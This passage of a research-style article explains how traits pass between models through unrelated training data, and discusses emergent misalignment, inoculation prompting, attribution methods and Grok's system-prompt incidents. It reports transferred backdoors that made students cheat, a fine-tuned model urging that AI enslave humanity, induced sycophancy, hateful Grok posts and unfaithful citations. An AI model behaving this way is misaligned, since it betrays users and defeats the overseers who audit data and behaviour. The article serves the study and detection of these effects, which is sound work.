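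Suppose that the teacher's own training changed its parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, its output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. To reduce the squared difference, the student moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the student is moving the same way as the teacher did:

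Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher. The square is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to this output. The argument holds whatever the output is about.

For example, let Δ be (3, 1) and J be (1, −1). Then JΔ is 2, the student moves in the direction (2, −2), and the dot product of this direction with Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. The student has moved towards the teacher overall, even though its second parameter moved away from the teacher's. A trait that depended only on the second parameter would get weaker. But if the teacher acquired a trait in one small gradient step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens this trait fastest, so the student's step can't weaken it.

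The argument assumes that both models start from the same parameters, that both changes are small, and that the student trains to match the teacher's outputs. A student that starts from different parameters has a different table J, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the product can be negative. Madl also points out that the theorem shows whether a trait can transfer, but not how much of it will.

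### A classifier that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. As Madl describes it, the network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and some extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on pictures of handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher did and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trains on a picture of a digit, it recognises digits much better than chance.

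In a replication, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students averaged 55% accuracy at recognising digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The gradient for matching the extra outputs agreed slightly with the gradient for recognising digits on 78% of training steps. Their average similarity was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Repeated over many steps, this very small bias was apparently enough to raise accuracy well above chance.

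Madl reports that this kind of transfer fails when the two networks start from different random parameters, as the theorem would suggest.

### What happens in language models

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment. A teacher with a prompt about owls has the same parameters as the student, so there is no Δ for the student to copy. Instead, the student has to change its parameters to imitate the effect of a prompt it is never given.

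How the trait passes on is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a single direction in the model's internal signals. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added only the direction, the trait still passed on. However, Hadley and Gultepe tried to learn such a direction from the numbers of teachers given an animal prompt, and it didn't reliably produce the animal preference.

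Researchers agree more about which parts of the data matter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. If an owl-loving teacher would write 325 where a cat-loving one would write 326, the last digit is a divergence token. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly stopped the transfer. This is a good counterfactual test, but someone who has only the data can't tell which tokens to leave out.

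The numbers may also have no hidden meaning for a reader to find, although a cat-loving teacher could in principle write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested for such meaningful associations by adding random noise to the weights of both models, which should drown them out. Transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They tried only one version of this test, but the result suggests that the teacher's numbers depend partly on accidental connections in the network, which the student shares.

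Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. This is an important limit, but calling the effect an artefact of LoRA seems too strong. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) got stronger transfer without LoRA by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers. This worked even in Llama models that had barely changed under the usual procedure.

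Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends on the system prompt. The table shows how often Qwen students named the wolf after learning from a wolf-loving teacher. The prompts differ mainly in whether they identify the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, or ChatGPT, made by OpenAI.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
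|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the bottom row named the wolf almost every time or almost never, depending on a sentence unrelated to wolves. Someone who tested it only under the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had learned nothing from the numbers.

### Beyond owls and identical models

Students can acquire skills and hidden behaviours as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students' accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a skilled teacher. The researchers found no system prompt that produced the same improvement. They also transferred a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Although the training data contained only numbers, the students tried to cheat in 58.3% of the test games.

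Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased existing text, and strict checks removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. Training a model on text that argues against a view can therefore make the model more likely to hold that view.

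The rule that both models must share a starting point also has exceptions. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Their own method generates no new text. It uses one model's probabilities to select, from 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers, the 25,000 that best agree with a prompt such as "You are extremely sycophantic". The selected pairs look unrelated to flattery, but training on them made several different models more sycophantic.

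Madl found another exception by training student models to imitate a teacher that favoured a particular commercial name, after removing the name from the training targets. The students' probability of producing the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40. They acquired the preference through other tokens that the model represents similarly to the name, and this effect doesn't depend on shared starting parameters.

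### Insecure code and the request that came with it

Number sequences mislead readers because the numbers seem unrelated to what a model learns from them. Text with a clear meaning can also mislead readers, because a model can learn different things from the same answer depending on the request.

Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. For example, one line lets everyone on a computer change a file. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the version published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it suggested that AI should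 enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that make the result much more informative. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose didn't become misaligned either, so the flaws in the code weren't enough on their own.

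The difference makes sense if we think about what kind of assistant would write such an answer. Giving flawed code to a teacher who wants it for a security class is helpful, but giving it to a user who wants a working program, without mentioning the flaws, is a betrayal. Training raises the probability of the answer given the request, and one way to do this is to turn the model into the sort of assistant that betrays its users.

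A model could learn to write bad code without otherwise changing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that models can learn such a narrow solution, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. It also reports that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that even careful readers of the data wouldn't have expected it.

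### Inoculation prompting

If the request in a training example changes what a model learns from the answer, developers can use this deliberately. Two papers from October 2025 proposed doing so, and both call the technique inoculation prompting. The developer trains the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

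In a toy experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training requests were neutral, the model learned both traits. When they asked for brevity, it became almost as playful but hardly any briefer, even though the answers were of the same kind.

The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, applied the idea to insecure code. A model trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved normally afterwards when it had no system prompt. But the prompt "You are evil" brought the misaligned behaviour back. "You write insecure code" also brought it back to some degree, and even a prompt about writing secure code had an effect. Inoculation seems to limit when the model shows the behaviour instead of preventing the model from learning it.

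The training loss may be part of the reason. Under cross-entropy, a token's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as its probability p rises. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, this factor falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training on the answer changes the model much less. This fits a finding by Wichers and colleagues, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), that instructions work better when they bring out the trait more strongly before training. *Inoculation Adapters* also reports that some instructions to be evil had little effect on an untrained model, perhaps because it refused them, while "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

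### What an inspector would have to know

The effect of a training answer therefore depends on the request and system prompt that accompany it, and on the model that learns from it. For a hidden trait, the effect also depends on which model wrote the answer and what instructions that model had. Someone who has only the answers can't determine what a model will learn from them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested how much content screening misses. They assembled four datasets that seemed harmless but shifted a model's preferences. After training on one of them, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected a problem in any of the four datasets.

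The team's method averages the model's internal signals over the dataset and adds the result to the untrained model while it answers test questions. The method predicted that the preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and training raised it to 30.0%. For Reagan it predicted only 22.0%. For New York City it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the preference fell to 3.4%. The team reports the best result from a range of settings, and a developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which setting to trust.

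Records of where data came from may be more useful than another reading of the text. OpenAI's European summary names some of the models that wrote synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so researchers could test those models for traits they might have passed on. But the summary doesn't give the prompts those models received or say whether they share starting parameters with GPT-6 Astra. Even knowing a teacher model's trait may not be enough to predict what the student model picks up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with a favourite colour could shift a student more towards a different colour than towards the teacher's favourite.

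### Can gradients find what readers miss?

A gradient measures how an example would change a model, whatever the example seems to be about. Gradient-based attribution might therefore detect influences that human readers can't, and there is good evidence that it does so for harmful advice.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the data and retrained, repeating each test 12 times. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that judges how harmful a text is.

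| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, so the influence scores reflected differences between them that judging harmfulness largely missed. Length and loss didn't predict influence well either. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples prevented only a small part of the misalignment, and the scores worked best for the model that had produced them.

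*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on four datasets, including insecure code, in which half of the examples were harmless. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models less "evil" in every case. The scores could have worked partly by separating good examples from bad ones, which a careful reader might also be able to do.

Reddy and colleagues tried to connect insecure code with the harmful answers that models give after fine-tuning on it. They measured how often a random insecure example had a gradient closer to those answers than a random secure example did, where 50% would be chance. After fine-tuning, the figure was 60.4% for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. Before fine-tuning, it was 55.2% for Qwen and 43.1% for Mistral. In this test, gradients could help explain misalignment that had already appeared but would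 have been of little or no use for predicting it.

With ordinary data, they had more success finding the examples that make a model less safe before training on them. They took Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples, and removed the fifth whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. A small Qwen model trained on the rest complied in 37% of attempts to get it to fulfill harmful requests, compared with 47.7% for a model trained on the full dataset. Removing the fifth whose content a language model judged least safe barely lowered that rate, to 47.3%. The gradient method had removed many arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code, which few people would have flagged as a safety risk.

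The evidence is much weaker for number sequences. Madl predicted transfer in the digit classifier almost perfectly by comparing the student's first gradient with the change in the teacher's parameters, but no such check worked reliably in language models. Hadley and Gultepe found that average gradients partly revealed the teacher's preferred animal when the preference came from a direction added to the teacher's internal signals, but revealed nothing useful when it came from a system prompt, as in the standard experiment. Even in the first case, they needed a list of candidate animals to compare with.

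Hu and colleagues had better results with gradients when they looked for a system prompt that would make the whole dataset more probable, rather than scoring each example. In theory, the teacher's real prompt does this best. For four sets of animal numbers, the real prompts gave an average loss of 0.410, compared with 0.516 for Qwen's default prompt, so the numbers contain information about the animal. Their method, SALVE, first uses gradients to find a string of artificial tokens that lowers the loss. It then prompts the model to put these tokens into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best.

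SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. For the cat numbers, it produced a prompt about an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Seven other search methods, including several that also used gradients, never named an animal. SALVE can also invent details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt it recovered from the sycophancy data. Hu and colleagues tested it mainly on datasets built to contain a hidden trait, so it's unclear how often it would find one in ordinary training data.

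SALVE also recovered the animal from numbers that had barely changed the Llama students trained on them. It can therefore reveal a trait in the data, but finding out whether a model learns that trait still requires training one.

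## Editing a text prompt to find what caused the output

Deleting a sentence from a prompt and generating new outputs is a counterfactual test that takes much less compute than retraining a model. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) systematically search for the smallest set of words or sentences whose removal largely eliminates a chosen property of the outputs, such as toxicity or a political slant.

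The idea comes from explanations of automated decisions, such as telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. Goethals and colleagues name four difficulties in applying it to text generators, and deal with them as follows:

1. A loan decision is yes or no, but a generated text is not. They run a classifier on each output to score it for one property, such as how negative it is.
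2. Most earlier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, but word order and grammar matter in a prompt. They divide the prompt into words or sentences and keep everything else in place.
3. There are many ways to take out part of a prompt, including deletion, masking and paraphrase, and the choice can change the explanation. They mostly put underscores in its place, which signals to the model that something is hidden.
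4. The same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. They generate a batch of outputs for each version and compare the batches.

In the simplest example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, and most of the stories were negative. Without "horrible", the average sentiment became positive, but some stories were still very negative. The word therefore explains the negative output if the aim is a positive average, but not if the aim is to avoid very negative stories altogether.

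### Searching a four-sentence prompt

Suppose a rail company's chatbot is often rude to customers. A tester generates 25 replies to the same complaint with each version of its prompt, and a classifier counts the rude ones. These figures are invented:

| Version of the prompt | Rude replies out of 25 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 13 | 52% |
| Without "You answer questions about train tickets." | 14 | 56% |
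| Without "Be blunt." | 12 | 48% |
| Without "Never apologise." | 13 | 52% |
| Without "Reply in English." | 11 | 44% |
| Without "Be blunt." and "Never apologise." | 2 | 8% |

The standard error of a rate p from n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near one half and 25 replies, this is √(0.25/25) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 14 points, so the drop to 44% without "Reply in English" is no evidence of an effect. Reducing that error to 5 points would take 200 replies per version.

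Removing any one sentence alone seems to make no difference. But removing both "Be blunt" and "Never apologise" lowers the rate of rude replies by 44 points, about four times the standard error of that difference. Either sentence is enough to make the chatbot rude, so the tester has to remove both to reduce the rudeness.

The search procedure, PCE-1, can find such pairs. It first checks that the score for the full prompt is above a threshold, which could be 25% here. It then masks each sentence in turn, and any sentence whose masking brings the score below the threshold is an explanation by itself. Next it tries combinations of the remaining sentences, starting with the smallest. When a combination works, PCE-1 skips all larger combinations that contain it, so that no explanation includes an unnecessary part.

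The number of combinations grows quickly. A prompt with 20 sentences has 190 pairs of sentences, so testing every sentence and every pair with 25 replies each would take 5,250 replies. Goethals and colleagues stopped each search after five explanations or 60 seconds.

### Headlines, toxic text and dog ownership

They tested the procedure on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first experiment, the models wrote news stories from headlines, and a classifier labelled the stories as left, centre or right. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote right-leaning stories in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, but masking "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1. It's hard to see how "to" could give a story a political slant. Perhaps the gap made the text less like a headline,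 so OLMo wrote something other than a normal news story.

Ten runs is also a very small sample. If a headline's true rate is 60% and masking a word has no effect, the masked version will still score below 5 out of 10 about 17% of the time. Testing a ten-word headline would then produce one or two false explanations on average. Scores of 0 or 1 are much less likely to be due to chance.

A test on new headlines gives better evidence. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to how common they were, and picked 100 unused headlines that contained many of them. OLMo's stories were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% of the time for random ones. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", lowered the rate from 49.8% to 31.4%.

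Some of that drop could come from rewording alone, because the team didn't try replacing other words in the same headlines. It did make this comparison with long story prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences the search found lowered the stories' average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing random sentences lowered it to 0.31. In 31.6% of cases, the randomly chosen text was also part of an explanation, which would make the two results more alike.

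Explanations for the story prompts contained about two sentences on average, so the problem of sentences that matter only in combination does arise in practice. In one prompt, which parodied an argument about rights, the search had to mask both "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and a similar sentence about coercion to bring the negativity score from almost 1 down to 0.

The results for toxic text are weaker. The team wrote new prompts around five words from the explanations, and 3.0% of OLMo's outputs were toxic, compared with 2.3% when the words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples of each kind, the standard error of this difference would be about 2 percentage points, so there is no good evidence that the explanations helped.

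### Removing parts at random

Removal can also explain a single answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, studied models that answer questions using supplied documents. Their method removes a random selection of sentences from the documents, with a 50% chance for each sentence, and calculates the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. After many such removals, it fits a simple formula:

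log[p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences, while removing each sentence separately would have taken 98 runs.

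ContextCite uses the exact probability of one answer, so it doesn't need to generate a batch of outputs for each version of the prompt. But the user needs access to the model's probabilities, and the scores explain that answer rather than a general tendency. The method also found malicious instructions hidden in documents, ranking them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

Random removal would help with the rude chatbot too. Removing one sentence at a time gives "Be blunt" a score of 4 points and "Never apologise" a score of 0. Fitting a similar formula to the rates for all four combinations of these sentences gives them scores of 24 and 20. These scores are higher because one of the combinations has neither sentence. But the formula predicts a rate of 62% for the full prompt instead of 52%, because it can only add effects together and so can't represent that either sentence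 is enough on its own.

Methods that test each text on its own have the opposite problem. *TracLLM* (2025) gives an example in which a model needs two texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Neither text makes this answer likely by itself, so both would get low scores. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both problems by averaging a text's effect over the different orders of adding the texts. They give the chatbot's two sentences scores of 24 and 20 as well, but calculating them for a long prompt takes many more runs.

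*SPEX* (2025) finds important combinations among about 1,000 parts of a prompt, but needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it fits decision trees, which can represent combinations, to the results of random masking. It predicted the effects of masking roughly 15% to 25% better than a simple additive formula.

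*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) instead uses removals on example prompts to learn which of a model's attention signals indicate the text it relies on. The method can then use those signals to explain a new answer without further removals. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token separately. If the model meets a mathematical stability condition, the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the prompt. But even a perfect estimate of single removals would miss the chatbot's two sentences.

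### Citations that support an answer without causing it

Many chatbots search for documents, add them to the prompt and cite them in the answer. These citations don't always show where a statement came from, though readers may assume they do. A model asked for the capital of Germany could answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. The citation is correct because the page supports the statement, but unfaithful because the model didn't use the page to produce it. They reported that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

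Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with better controls. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt. Citations changed in this way for 145 of 1,123 statements (13%) on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on questions based on other web pages.

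Their controls show how easily such tests can mislead. In one variant, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in every case before the edit and in 79% to 90% of cases after it, so the high rate after the edit doesn't show that the added words caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon summary now contained words from the answer. A moved citation also doesn't show where the answer came from. Deleting the Heath Ledger article would test the answer's source more directly, but if the answer stayed the same, the model could have relied on its training or on another passage.

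Some evidence suggests that models do use the documents. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier that reads models' internal signals attributed 87.1% of answers to the supplied text when the models could also have answered from memory. So a model may often use its documents and still cite the wrong one.

### Grok's hidden instructions

A system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without its users knowing. This happened at least three times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt for an incident in February and another on 14 May, when Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. After the May incident, xAI restored the previous prompt (The Decoder, 2025) and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.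 Anthropic had published Claude's prompts since August 2024, so Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* is wrong to call this a first for a leading AI company.

In July the cause was harder to find. Late on 7 July, a code update added old instructions to the ones Grok received, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was live for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, as ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports.

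xAI then ran "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that the company blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The last told it to "reply to the post just like a human" and be engaging. xAI said that these lines made Grok put engagement above its core values and repeat the hateful views of other posts in a thread.

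This is the right kind of test, but xAI doesn't say in its explanation how many replies it generated, how often they were offensive with and without each line, or whether the lines had an effect separately or only together. An instruction to match a post's tone may be harmless in replies to most posts, but much less so in replies to a hateful one when another line tells the model not to worry about causing offence.

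### Testing a published prompt

Outsiders can run such tests if the prompt is published and they have access to the model. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt but said the left under the 6 July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect".

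By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but its answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to the newspaper article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant, though comparing whole prompts doesn't show which lines were responsible.

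Such a test works only if the published prompt is the one the model receives. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its published prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line was an obvious possible cause when Grok praised Hitler a few days later. But xAI blamed a similar line about offending people, and *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison) points out that this line wasn't in any of the prompts xAI had published. Anyone who tried to reproduce the incident from the published prompts would therefore have been testing text that lacked the line xAI blamed.

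Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its website and apps but left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice on safety and security agree to include the system prompt in a report on their model, but they don't have to make the prompt public.

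Changing a prompt can also stop a behaviour that the prompt didn't cause. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model had inferred it should agree with its owner. xAI added an instruction to the prompt that responses must come from "independent analysis". This instruction, like OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex, may suppress a habit without showing what caused it.

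### Damaged prompts, classifier errors and new versions

Unlike Steerling-8B, most language models have not learned to treat a mask as missing information, so a row of underscores may change their output for reasons unrelated to the hidden words. Goethals and colleagues got similar results with special masking tokens, but those also leave a gap in the prompt. The evidence that a sentence caused the output would be more convincing if deleting the sentence, masking it and replacing it with a neutral one all had the same effect.

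Classifiers also make mistakes. If a classifier misses 10% of rude replies and wrongly flags 10% of polite ones, a fall in rudeness from 60% to zero will look like a fall from 58% to 10%. The problem is more serious if the classifier reacts to the subject of a text. The political classifier might label stories about Netanyahu as right-leaning because right-leaning outlets wrote more of them in its training data. Masking the name would then change the story's subject and therefore its label, even if the slant stayed the same.

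Results for one set of test prompts may not hold for another. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared prompts made from templates with prompts that a language model wrote. GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 both gave political stances further from neutral in response to the template prompts.

A new model version can make earlier results obsolete. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked two versions of Grok about abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question. In July, Grok 4.3 took a position with 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, and they can no longer query Grok 3 to investigate it.

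Goethals and colleagues note that their method finds no explanation when a model leans the same way whatever the prompt. Finding none suggests that the behaviour comes from the model itself, although a search that stops after 60 seconds may have missed a combination of edits.

A successful edit can show which words in a prompt caused the output, but not why the model responds to them as it does. Llama and OLMo wrote right-leaning stories equally often from the headline about RFK Jr., but the search identified different words as the cause in each model. The prompt was the same, so the difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

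## Linking the words of an image prompt to the picture

Deleting words works for image prompts too. People often also want to know which parts of the picture each word affected, for example whether "rusty" changed only a shovel or also the shed behind it. Researchers usually try to answer this with heatmaps made from signals inside the model.

A text-to-image model first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a network that turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Tokens affect each other's vectors, so "bank" can have a different vector in "river bank" than in "savings bank". At each denoising step, the image network uses these vectors through a mechanism called cross-attention. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) gives the standard formula for the attention weights:

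M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q contains a "query" vector for each region of the noisy picture, K contains a "key" vector for each token, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The dot product of a query and a key scores how well the region and the token match. Softmax turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The region then receives a mixture of the tokens' "value" vectors in those proportions, which affects what the network draws there.

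### From weights to a heatmap

In an invented example with two words and four regions, the weight of "dog" in the top-left region is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88.

| Region | Score for "dog" | Score for "ball" | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

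The four weights of "dog" form its heatmap, which is bright on the left and almost dark in the bottom right. To get an outline of the dog, a program can keep every region with at least 40% of the highest weight, which is 0.35 here. That includes the top right, even if it shows only sky, because a region's weights must add up to 1 whether or not any word fits.

A real model computes such weights in many layers, in several parallel "heads" per layer, and at every denoising step. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines these weights for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its method, DAAM, enlarges all of a word's weight maps to the size of the picture and adds them up.

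To test DAAM, the team generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions, outlined the object for each noun by hand and compared these outlines with DAAM's. The score is the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. For 80 common types of object, DAAM averaged 64.8%, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture and 79% to 84% for networks trained to outline objects. DAAM still scored 60.8% when the team swapped nouns between captions to produce strange scenes.

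Tang and colleagues also found that related words interfere with each other. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" and "a cake and a bus". Both things appeared in 52% of the pictures when they were of the same kind, and in 61% when they weren't. The heatmaps of related words overlapped by 46.7% on average, about twice as much as those of unrelated words (22.9%). The overlapping attention may cause the model to leave one thing out, or it may be a result of the omission. If the model draws only a giraffe, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" may both highlight it because there is no other animal in the picture.

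### Better maps for newer models

DAAM was the first method of its kind for a large diffusion model, but it is now mainly of historical interest because developers have largely replaced the U-Net, the type of network it was designed for, with diffusion transformers such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. In these transformers, prompt tokens and image regions pass through the same attention layers, and the tokens' vectors change from layer to layer.

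*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for making heatmaps with Flux. The user chooses some words, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the program processes their vectors alongside the picture. These vectors take in information from the picture without changing it. To make a heatmap, the program compares each word's vector with each region's vector after the attention step, instead of using the attention weights. The table gives the same overlap score as before, on two collections of photos.

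| Method | Image model | Photos of one main object | Photos with several kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 11.0% |
| Attention weights | Flux | 59.9% | 27.0% |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0% | 51.4% |

The improvement is largest where a map has to tell objects apart, which is also what an explanation of a complex prompt needs.

Some layers match words to regions much better than others. *Seg4Diff* (2025) found that the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 3 was best. Using that layer alone, it scored 89.2% on a set of photos with 20 types of object, compared with 66.4% for an earlier method based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) similarly refines DAAM by selecting the heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging all of them.

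### Does a heatmap show cause?

A method that outlines objects more accurately doesn't necessarily explain better why they are in the picture. Helbling and colleagues tested ConceptAttention by adding noise to real photos and passing them through Flux. No prompt had produced the objects in those photos, so the scores show that the model can locate a dog but don't show that the word "dog" put it there. ConceptAttention can also make an accurate map for "sky" when the prompt doesn't mention the sky, and it is designed so that this added word has no effect on the picture.

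Maps can even highlight an object for the wrong word. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, explain why a map for "cat" may highlight a dog. Words with related meanings have similar vectors, so the vector for "cat" contains part of the vector for "dog". If the map depends linearly on the word's vector, then

map("cat") = s · map("dog") + remainder

where s is the similarity of the two vectors, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Across all pairs of 1,000 object names, the average similarity was 0.59. Attention weights aren't exactly linear because of the softmax, so for DAAM this is only an approximation. In Seg4Diff, even padding tokens, which fill unused space in a prompt and have no meaning, produced maps in the shape of objects.

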